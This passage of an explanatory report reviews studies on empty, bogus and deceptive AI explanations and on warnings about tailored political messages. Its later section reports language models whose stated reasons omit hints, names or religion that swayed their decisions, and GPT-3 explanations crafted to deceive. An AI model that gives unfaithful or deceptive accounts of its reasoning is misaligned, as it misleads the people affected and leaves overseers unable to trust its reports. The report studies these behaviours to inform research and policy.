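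Several pupils noticed that the empty explanation gave no real reason for the recommendation. One wanted to know why it was better to solve that exercise. Another was satisfied because the algorithm had recommended the exercise: "thus I trust the algorithm". Two pupils who got no explanation at all thought they had received one.

However, pupils in both explanation groups, including those given the empty explanation, accepted more of the recommended exercises than pupils given no explanation. An empty explanation can therefore make people follow a system's recommendations without making them trust it more, and a questionnaire about trust would miss this effect. Following the recommendations was harmless here, because a pupil who accepts a badly chosen exercise loses only a few minutes.

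A larger experiment used a better test of whether explanations were useful. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which imaginary people should claim their state pension to get the most money. They practised on ten cases in three groups of 63, one with useful explanations, one with empty explanations and one with none. All three groups then solved ten more cases without help for a cash bonus.

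People who had received useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than those who had received empty ones, and earned higher bonuses than either of the other groups. People learned nothing measurable from the empty explanations, yet they rated both kinds as equally satisfying. A company that judged its explanations by a satisfaction survey could replace useful ones with empty ones and see no drop in its ratings.

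### False reasons for a Eurovision winner

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that were false rather than just empty. These "bogus" explanations sound plausible but have no connection with how the system reached its answer. At the University of Bremen, they asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants saw the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of each song and answered. They then saw an AI's predictions, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time, and could change their answers.

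Half the participants also got an explanation for each prediction. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT explain the prediction as if it were based on that line.

Seven of the 40 people who were given explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who weren't. Spillner and colleagues describe the first group as slightly less likely to follow the AI, but the difference was not significant. On average, both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The explanations didn't persuade people to follow the AI, and there is no clear evidence that they discouraged people from following it.

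People given bogus explanations reported somewhat more trust in the AI, although only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them plausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which an AI that had read only the lyrics could not have known about.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

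False explanations were much more effective in an experiment reported in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025). In the part on news headlines, 589 Americans rated how true each of 20 headlines was on a scale from 1 to 5, got feedback from an AI and could then revise their rating, which gave 11,780 observations. One group saw only a label, "true" or "false", and another also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-3. In both groups the feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

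| Effect of deceptive feedback on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label misled people more than the explanation did, though the explanation added to the effect. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) found something similar when 300 Americans judged health claims. More than half moved towards the AI's verdict even when it came with no explanation, and the verdict often mattered more than whether the explanation was good, bad or missing.

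Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may be the cause, as with fake news. A simpler reason could be that honest feedback often agrees with what people already think, so their ratings have less room to change.

Logical flaws made some explanations less convincing. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is right. Suppose a false headline says that a town has banned bicycles. "True, because the council has outlawed all two-wheeled vehicles" is valid, although the council did no such thing. "True, because bicycle accidents have increased" is invalid, because accidents could increase without a ban. For false headlines, people believed the invalid explanations significantly less, which roughly cancelled the extra effect of having an explanation. For true headlines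 that the AI called false, invalid explanations worked about as well as valid ones.

People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no less likely to be persuaded by deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to be persuaded. A 2026 model could probably write more convincing explanations than GPT-3, with fewer logical gaps.

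These explanations were arguments for a claim, not accounts of why the AI had treated the reader as it did. They are therefore closer to the arguments in the chatbot conversation about a referendum than to a lender's refusal notice.

### Wrong scores for job applicants

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), studied the person who makes the decision. At Saarland University, they asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an AI system's suitability score. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected the score.

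The charts were meant to expose the mistakes. One showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against them, although the CV showed that the grade was above average, so anyone who compared the two should have noticed the mistake.

Participants noticed something was wrong with the low scores. They found these scores less expected than the accurate ones, which accounted for their lower trust in the system. They also moved an average of 27 points out of 100 away from the low scores, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. But people who saw charts were no more surprised by the wrong scores than people who didn't, and they stayed closer to those scores, even though they felt they understood the system better. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, and no group saw an empty chart. So we can't tell from this study whether people were persuaded by what the bars showed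 or simply by having a chart.

This is worrying for the applicants, because a manager who sees an explanation may correct fewer of the system's mistakes. An applicant who received the same chart could object more easily, because she knows her own grade and would probably see at once that the system had misread it.

### When people see through an explanation

The copier experiment suggests that people examine a reason more closely when more is at stake. The later experiments hardly test this, because their stakes were all low or imaginary, and no participant had lost a job or been refused a loan. People who have would have more reason to read an explanation carefully, but they usually know less about the system than a pupil knows about whether an exercise is too hard.

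Whether people could check what the AI told them accounts for more of the differences. The Eurovision participants had heard the songs and were right about two-thirds of the time on their own, while the AI was right half the time, so they did well to ignore it. People reading an unfamiliar headline had nothing to compare the explanation with. Both experiments asked for an answer before showing the AI's, so answering first does not seem to be enough protection. Having the evidence available does not seem to be enough either, since the Saarland participants had the CVs in front of them.

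People who aren't looking for an error will also miss it unless it is obvious. The pupils could see that "the algorithm calculated it" gave them no information, and some headline readers noticed when a conclusion did not follow. But few people will ask whether an AI could have heard a singer's delivery. This would make a fluent false explanation more dangerous than an empty one, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

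The effect of empty explanations may also depend on whether people think they are dealing with a machine. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people believed a human was involved in the decision, but not when they believed a machine had made it. They cite a similar result for content moderation, where empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but did not have this effect for AI moderators. If this holds more widely, the copier result may apply less to automated refusals than to letters signed by staff.

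### Why a test needs a placebo group

Most tests of explanations compare people who got one with people who didn't. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca et al., 2020) found that explanations raised trust in the AI from 3.17 to 3.56 and the share of correct answers from 68% to 74% in a task about the fat content of food. The better answers suggest the content was useful. But without a group that got empty explanations, we can't tell how much of the extra trust came from the content and how much from getting an explanation at all.

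Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend adding a placebo group, as medical trials do. The total effect then splits into two parts:

real − none = (empty − none) + (real − empty)

The first part is the effect of getting something that looks like a reason, and the second is the effect of what it says. Suppose a lender tests its refusal notice on volunteers with invented credit files, all of which contain an error that led to the refusal. The results might look like this:

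| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal as fair | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Find the error | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Informative notices raise acceptance by 20 points, but the middle column shows that 15 of those points come from the form alone. Without that column, the lender might report all 20 as the effect of informative notices. Every refusal in the test was wrong, so none of the increase was good for the volunteers. The second row shows the benefit of the content, since only the real explanation helped people find the error.

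The lender would still need the group without explanations, because an empty explanation can annoy people and so make the real one look better than it is. Some pupils disliked the empty explanation on the maths website. Real explanations can also do harm. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust in a trustworthy system compared with giving none. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or too complex. An empty explanation of the same length could help show whether length was the problem.

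The lender would need a fourth group to test whether people can tell a true explanation from a false one, which a placebo group cannot show. Notices to this group would give a plausible but false reason, such as low income when the real cause was a missed payment. If these volunteers were as satisfied, and as confident that they understood the decision, as those given the true reason, the lender would know that it could not rely on customer feedback to detect false notices. It would have to run the test on volunteers because Regulation B requires American lenders to give real applicants their actual reasons.

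## Warnings that a message was tailored to its reader

The man who argued with a chatbot about a referendum might be better able to weigh its arguments if someone told him that he was talking to a machine, that it picked arguments to suit him, or what the people paying for it wanted him to do.

Disclosures that a message came from a machine, that it was tailored to its reader, and who gains if the reader changes sides are easy to confuse, because they all sound like warnings about manipulation. But a machine can send everyone the same message, and a human canvasser can tailor hers on each doorstep. A reader who knows the source of a message and whether it was tailored still may not know who gains from it. Researchers have tested all three disclosures, mostly on single messages rather than conversations.

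### Political ads matched to a personality

Microtargeting means choosing or wording a message to fit the inferred traits of its recipient. One such trait is openness to experience, which is how strongly a person prefers new experiences to familiar ones.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, showed people ten real political ads from Facebook and asked how persuasive they found each one, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants also answered a personality questionnaire, and a language model estimated how open a reader each ad would appeal to. After putting both scores on a common scale, written z, the researchers calculated:

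mismatch = |z(reader's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

In two studies, of 440 and about 800 people, each extra unit of mismatch between reader and ad lowered the ad's rating by 0.07 and 0.08 points respectively. If a reader is one unit above average and the ad suits someone one unit below, the mismatch is 2, and she rates the ad about 0.15 points lower than one that matches her perfectly.

The researchers then had two OpenAI models rewrite ads for more and less open readers. Matching had no significant effect with GPT-3's ads. With ads from the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, each unit of mismatch lowered scores by 0.03 points. Newer models would probably do better.

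These effects are small. Simchon and his co-authors calculate that perfect matching, compared with a typical mismatch, would lead 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to rate an ad above the middle of the scale. They count these people as persuaded, but rating an ad 3.1 instead of 2.9 is a much smaller change than switching one's vote. They suggest software that would warn people when an ad matches their personality suspiciously well.

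### A warning that covers the ad

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested warnings in three studies with people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each person rated 15 political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK, shown without pictures or the advertiser's name. Ten ads matched the person's openness and five did not. A warning covered five of the matching ads, picked at random, until the person closed it.

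In the later two studies, the warning read, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you." It added that such content was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. Participants read in the instructions what microtargeting was and that a browser extension had compared the text with their personality test. In Study 1, the explanation was part of the warning itself. Study 2b repeated Study 2a with people who had never taken part in the team's experiments.

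| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 666 | 432 | 669 |
| Average rating of matching ads without a warning | 2.69 | 2.75 | 2.83 |
| Points lost if the ad did not match | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Points lost if a matching ad had a warning | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chance of detecting a 5% reduction | 99.5% | 94.6% | 99.1% |

Ads matched to their readers did better in all three studies. The warning had a statistically significant effect only in Study 2b, and barely so. Carrella and his co-authors conclude that the warning had no meaningful impact.

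The studies clearly show that the warning did not remove the advantage of matching, but they are less able to rule out a partial effect. A 5% reduction from 2.75 is about 0.14 points, nearly the whole 0.15-point advantage in Study 2a. The researchers could therefore be confident of detecting a warning that removed most of the advantage, but might well have missed one that removed a third of it. Their test that treated any effect below 0.126 points as practically zero has the same problem. A rough average of the three studies, with more weight on the more precise ones, suggests that the warning removed about a quarter of the advantage, which is still a poor result for a warning nobody could overlook.

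The design may also hide part of the effect. Everyone in the later studies read about microtargeting before seeing any ads, so they may have been suspicious even of ads without warnings. A pilot study with 565 people partly avoided this problem by showing warnings to only one group. It found no significant reduction either, but had only a 25% chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking for.

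A more basic weakness is that the study measured persuasiveness by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Overall, I like this ad". Someone can think an ad suits her and still vote as she always has. Carrella and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may even have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad was right for them. Researchers disagree about how well such ratings predict real persuasion. In support of the ratings, the team cites a study in which anti-vaping ads that people found more persuasive later left them less inclined to vape. A better test of the warning would measure people's opinions on the issue before and after they see the ad.

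### Recognising a tailored ad

People can learn to spot tailored ads for themselves. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021), British women aged 18 to 40 saw ten beauty ads, half written for extraverts ("Love the spotlight") and half for introverts ("Beauty isn't always about being on show"). The women had to say whether each ad was aimed at someone with their personality.

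Before judging the ads, some of the 284 women in the first experiment answered eight questions about extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. They judged 90% of the ads correctly. Women who instead learned about their attitude to technology judged 64% correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

A second experiment, with 544 women, tested parts of this training. Those who only read a description of extraversion got 72% right, hardly better than the 70% for women who read an unrelated description. Those who also answered the questions, but got no feedback, reached 83%. It seems people need to think about how extraverted they are. A notice such as "this ad is aimed at extraverts" might therefore not help someone much if she has never considered whether she is one.

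The experiments did not measure whether the women found the ads less appealing once they recognised them as tailored. The women were also looking for tailored ads because the researchers had asked them to, and people scrolling through a feed rarely look for them. A woman who correctly identifies a lipstick ad as written for introverts may still feel understood and buy the lipstick. With Carrella's warning, people in effect did not have to detect the tailoring themselves, and the matching ads still kept most of their advantage.

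### When the use of data puts people off

A notice can weaken an ad if it reveals a targeting practice people object to. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, began by asking 149 people which of 30 targeting practices Facebook should use. People were more willing to accept targeting based on data from the same website than on data from other sites, and on facts they had stated than on traits a company had inferred. Kim and her co-authors compare this to friendship. You might tell two friends that you are trying to lose weight, but not want one to tell the other, or a third to guess.

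They then tested notices next to ads. In one experiment, 449 people browsed films online and saw an ad for an invented bookshop. In another, 348 people filled in a short profile and saw an ad for an online art gallery. Participants rated their interest in visiting and buying from 1 to 7.

| Notice next to the ad | Average interest |
|---|---|
| **Bookshop:** none | 3.87 |
| Based on clicks on this website | 3.56 |
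| Based on clicks on another website | 2.83 |
| **Art gallery:** none | 2.96 |
| Based on what you stated about yourself | 3.10 |
| Based on what we inferred about you | 2.52 |

Only the notices about other websites and inferred traits reduced interest significantly compared with no notice.

This may explain part of Carrella's result. Participants knew that the researchers had used answers they themselves had given on the platform where they were taking the survey. Both the source of the information and the place it was used are acceptable by Kim's standards, and Carrella and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the weak effect. A warning that a party had inferred someone's personality from her browsing might have a stronger effect, but neither team tested that.

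Still, people can lose interest in an ad without judging it more accurately. Everyone in the bookshop experiment saw the same ad for the same shop, and the shop was no worse when the notice mentioned another website. People who reject messages because of the data behind them will reject some good ones and remain exposed to manipulative messages based on data they don't mind sharing.

Notices can even help the advertiser. Kim's team ran field tests on two websites where members of loyalty schemes spend their points. The first test had 9,079 users. Changing the heading "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the click rate from about 9% to 10%, and people spent more on the recommended products. In the second test, with 1,862 users, a heading that mentioned "what you've shared with us" raised the click rate from about 8% to 12% but did not significantly change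 spending.

A company that writes its own notices has a reason to mention the data people accept and leave out the rest. A notice can easily do this and still be true. Facebook's ad notice, for example, tended to name the most common attribute and omit more revealing ones.

### Labels that people miss

Carrella and Kim made sure that people saw their notices, but labels on real ads have to compete with the ad for attention. In *Invisible transparency*, Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 177 students as they scrolled through a mock Facebook feed with one party's ad among seven posts, then asked the students how many of the posts had been sponsored.

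| Label on the ad | Looked at the label | Correctly recalled one sponsored post |
|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 35.9% | 9.7% |
| "Sponsored – paid for by" and the party's name | 41.0% | 17.9% |
| The same words in a blue frame around the ad | 42.9% | 48.6% |

Students spent about 14 seconds on the ad and, on average, roughly half a second on the label. The frame did not significantly increase the number who looked at the words, but far more students remembered that the post was an ad. Some of those who remembered had never looked directly at the label, so they may have noticed the frame out of the corner of their eye, or guessed.

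Larger text does not ensure that people notice a label either. *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels* (Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues, 2021) tested 17 versions of labels on a Dutch trade union's video about the minimum wage, with 2,424 people. The text labels appeared for ten seconds in large white letters on black, yet most people did not notice most of them. The exceptions included two long, two-screen notices, one modelled on the then-proposed Digital Services Act. People who noticed a label understood the advertiser's goals better, but they may just have been paying more attention.

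*Balancing perceptions of targeting* (Jansen and Krämer, 2023) reported much better recall after asking 450 German Instagram users to look closely at a single political post for at least 15 seconds. Even then, only 32% remembered the standard "Sponsored" label, while 84% remembered a prominent notice saying that the message was targeted at them based on their age, gender and online behaviour. The notice helped people recognise the targeting, but those who saw it were no more worried about their privacy or inclined to protect it than those who saw the standard label.

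People who recognised the targeting tended to find the post more useful. The post agreed with their views on climate policy, which may be why it seemed both personal and useful to them. The finding therefore does not show that they welcomed being targeted.

*Shielding citizens?* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,331 people that tested notices modelled on the Digital Services Act and on an American bill, the Honest Ads Act. The notices made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, but there was only a slim chance that the notices made the ad less effective. The notices seem to inform people better than they protect them, though informing and protecting may not be different things here. A voter who understands exactly what a trade union wants may still agree with it about the minimum wage.

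People often recognise an ad without a label, but they may not notice that it was targeted. Noetzel, Binder and Matthes (2024), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, interviewed 25 people in Austria about posts they had just read. All of them recognised the parties' posts as advertising, mainly from the slogans and tone, and nobody relied on the "Sponsored" line. But nobody realised that the posts were targeted, although the researchers had matched some to the participants' preferred party, interests, age and gender. Even after hearing how targeting works, participants said they would identify a targeted post only by whether it came from a party they liked, a test that would miss targeted ads from parties they disliked.

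Many of the 25 had other defences, such as skipping anything political, distrusting politicians, or noticing when a promise did not fit the party's record. Noetzel and her co-authors thought those who tried to give every party a fair hearing were the most vulnerable. A warning for them would have to leave that habit intact, because it also lets them learn from good arguments.

### Labels on AI messages and persuasive chatbots

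The man with the chatbot presumably knows that he is talking to a machine. A label would be more informative to someone who reads an email or post without knowing that an AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

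The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it. Calling the model an "expert" may have given the message some authority, so a plainer label could have a different effect. It is also not obvious that the label should have mattered, since a sound argument for paying student athletes is just as sound when a machine makes it.

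Chatbots can also adapt to the person during a conversation. Carrella and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent changed their mind were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If a third of people changed their minds after debating a human, for example, those higher odds would mean that about 48% did so after debating GPT-4. Without the personal information, GPT-4 still did better than humans, but its advantage was significantly smaller.

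A much larger set of experiments found that personalisation mattered less. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing them how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The most effective methods worked largely by getting models to make more factual claims, but they also increased the share of claims that were false.

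If this is right, a warning about tailoring could lead the man to wonder why the chatbot keeps bringing up schools, when the bigger risk is that some of its figures about schools are wrong. A more relevant warning would be "This chatbot's developers trained it to change people's minds", which would also lead him to ask who wanted that.

### What the speaker wants

van Gils, Müller and Prüfer (2026), in *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness*, tested what happens when people learn a speaker's interests. They used a game in a laboratory in Vienna, played by students for money, and the speakers were people. In each round one player, the sender, knew which of two equally likely situations was true, and sent messages about it to three voters. Two of the voters belonged to a majority and one to a minority, and the minority voter always gained from the opposite choice. The sender belonged to the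 majority with a probability of two-thirds, and earned most when the voters chose what suited the sender's own group.

A voter earned 90 points for the right choice, 27 for the wrong one and 60 for abstaining. If p is the chance that a message is true, voting as if it were true pays better than abstaining when:

90p + 27(1 − p) > 60

This holds if p is above roughly 52%. Suppose majority senders always tell majority voters the truth and minority senders always lie to them. A majority voter who can't tell the senders apart should then believe every message, because two-thirds of them are true. She will be fooled by the other third and earn 69 points on average. If she knows each sender's group, she can believe majority senders and abstain with minority senders, which raises her average to 80.

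The students came fairly close to this. When the researchers started disclosing the sender's group, majority voters' average earnings rose from about 68 to 77 points.

| Majority voters | Sender's group hidden | Sender's group disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Acted as if a majority sender's message was true | 74% | 91% |
| Acted as if a minority sender's message was true | 77% | 42% |

Trust rose when the sender shared the voter's interests and fell when the sender did not. None of the tests of labels and warnings about tailoring showed this kind of improvement, though most measured only whether people liked or trusted a message less.

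Disclosing the sender's group did not by itself significantly raise minority voters' average earnings, but they rose from about 62 to 77 points when senders also had to give everyone the same message. A majority sender could then mislead the minority voter only by misleading the majority too. Banning tailored messages without disclosing the sender's group did not significantly change either group's earnings.

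Real disclosures would be less clear-cut. The students knew that the disclosure was true, that there were only two possible interests, and exactly how each sender would gain. They also had at least 20 rounds of practice before the rounds the researchers analysed. The messages contained no arguments, so nobody could be persuaded by a good story or a wrong statistic. A real campaign can hide behind a group with a harmless name, and a general-purpose chatbot may have no stake in a local referendum.

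If one side of the referendum did pay for the chatbot, though, the man could use that information without knowing anything about personality traits or language models. He would know which side's arguments he had probably not heard, and could look up what that side says about schools.

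## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

The man could also ask the chatbot why it keeps bringing up schools. It might answer that the referendum would change schools more than anything else, which is plausible but may not be the real reason. People who apply for jobs or benefits face the same problem, because companies and agencies increasingly use language models to screen applicants and write the reasons for refusals.

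### Reasons written before and after an answer

A language model calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats. When the man asks his question, the model does the same with the whole conversation, including his question, so its answer is new text. No step looks up which of his remarks led to the arguments about schools, so the model may produce the real reason or just one that fits the conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, says they are unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

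Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text when it calculates the answer, so the reasoning can affect the outcome, unlike a justification written afterwards.

But a model can write down steps without depending on them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the new answer was wrong, the model had probably relied on the written step. One of Google's small Gemma models gave a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, compared with 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The researchers altered the arithmetic differently from the other tasks, but when they made the same kind of numerical change to harder arithmetic, the model gave a wrong answer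 in 64.5% of cases.

A model's written reasoning matters more to its answer when the task is hard for the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings, and a study in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. A model can probably rank a CV without writing anything down, so its written reasoning about a job applicant may have little to do with the ranking. Even reasoning that affects the ranking can leave out other factors that affected it.

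### Changing one applicant's name

Suppose a logistics company uses a language model to rank 20 applicants for warehouse manager and interviews the top five. Martin Weber comes seventh. A researcher then resubmits his application with one letter added to his first name.

| | Martin Weber | Martina Weber |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 7th | 4th |
| Interview | No | Yes |
| Stated reason | "Six years of relevant experience, but little of it leading large teams" | "Six years of relevant experience, including leading a team" |

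Both reasons are true of the CV, but Martin would see only the first and might spend a year looking for a chance to lead a bigger team.

This is the standard test of whether stated reasons are faithful:

1. Change one thing in the input and leave the rest alone.
2. Run the model on both versions and see whether the outcome changes.
3. If it does, check whether the stated reasons mention the thing that changed.

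A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the researcher needs many pairs of applications. Suppose she tests 1,000 applications, each under both a man's and a woman's name. The decision is the same in 940 pairs, only the woman gets an interview in 45, and only the man does in 15. If names made no difference, the 60 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The woman's name raises the interview rate by (45 − 15) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The researcher then reads the reasons given in those 60 pairs. If the reasons hardly ever mention the name or the applicant's sex, they leave out a factor that affected the decisions.

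### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Researchers first used this method mostly on test questions, with a hint at an answer as the added item. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, a team at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These rates were low, but reasoning models name such cues significantly more often than other models do, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025).

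Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 openly available reasoning models, whose reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact percentages depend on how acknowledgment is judged, since three methods gave results up to 13 percentage points apart on the same cases.

Young also found, using a keyword search, that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. This result matters more to an affected person, because a rejected applicant normally gets something like the final answer.

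Telling a model to disclose everything that influenced it can make it report influences that weren't there. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested a similar instruction on 11 models. Without special instructions, they mentioned a hint in 20.7% of trials, a figure that also covers trials in which the hint had no effect. When Mehta told them to look for and report hints, they always did, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none, and got fewer answers right. If Martin's employer gave its model a similar instruction, he might read that his name had influenced the ranking whether it had or not.

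Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they nearly always said yes. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it when asked, whether or not it had affected the first answer. The replies therefore don't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models see the hints and choose not to report them.

### Hiring, loans and tailored advice

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart to Martin's case. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions for hiring. One language model proposed features that might matter, and software then added or removed each feature and compared the decisions. The researchers reported a feature as hidden if it significantly changed the outcomes and the tested model's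 reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

In hiring, changing names and pronouns moved interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or similar cues. Across all three tasks, none of the hidden effects of sex or race favoured men or the majority group.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as too serious a problem, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed when the religion was changed.

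Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex far more often than the other models, which made it look more transparent. The test was not meant to count a model that merely repeated these details, but it did count one that said the applicant's background was irrelevant. If the background had affected the decision, an applicant who read such a denial could be worse off than one who read nothing about it.

The seven models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models employers use now. A language model wrote the altered applications and may sometimes have changed more than it should have. Arcuschin and colleagues think this could have affected the direction of some results but is unlikely to explain a pattern that recurs across thousands of inputs and several companies' models.

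Removing names from CVs would not prevent bias. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on anonymised CVs and found that the languages listed were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities gave clues to sex. They also found that asking a model to explain its choice may increase the bias.

The nearest evidence for the case of the man with the chatbot comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with clues to the user's leanings. The answers followed those leanings roughly half the time. The models mentioned a decision to tailor the answer in their reasoning less often when they had to infer the leaning than when a summary stated it. They also mentioned it less often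 when the clue came from retrieved material, such as emails or notes, than when it was in the user's message. Both patterns held for all 15 models. The man mentioned his children but never asked for arguments aimed at parents, so the chatbot had to infer what would appeal to him.

### Whether models can report their internal states

A model's explanations would deserve more trust if the model could detect what was going on inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that conversation alone can't show whether a model can do this, because an invented report can sound exactly like a real one. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, instead inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model while it was running and checked whether the model's reports changed. In some settings, models detected the insertion and named the concept correctly.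 Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) found that models could not reliably tell this kind of tampering with their internal state from a change to the text they had been given. The models may therefore have detected something odd without identifying where it was. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later changed the internal state while keeping the visible text fixed, and found evidence that this change caused the models' reports to differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on whether models have privileged access to their own internal states as mixed.

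Even the favourable results would not help Martin much, because naming a concept that a researcher has just inserted is a different task from working out that a first name lowered one applicant's rank by three places.

### What the stated reasons can predict

The best case for models' explanations is that they help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on tasks such as judging whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. Five other language models saw each answer and predicted what the first model would answer in a slightly different case, once with its explanation and once without. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

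gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide.

Some of that information seems to come from the model itself. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations by other companies' models that had chosen the same answer. The difference is real but small. The other companies' models had no access to the GPT-5 models' internals, yet their plausible reasons for the same answers gave nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

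Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Explanations can pass this test on average and still omit a factor like Martin's name. In the invented hiring test, someone who assumed names never matter would correctly predict no change in 940 of the 1,000 pairs. An explanation about experience could help people predict most of the model's decisions and still be useless to an applicant who suspects discrimination.

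### How people explain their own choices

Martin's employer might reply that human managers don't know their real reasons either. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

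Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for their reasons do not observe the cause of their choice but pick a cause that seems plausible, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes an experiment in which people chose between two jams and then explained their choice while tasting it again. Sometimes the experimenters secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. In more than half of those cases, people didn't notice and justified a choice they had not made.

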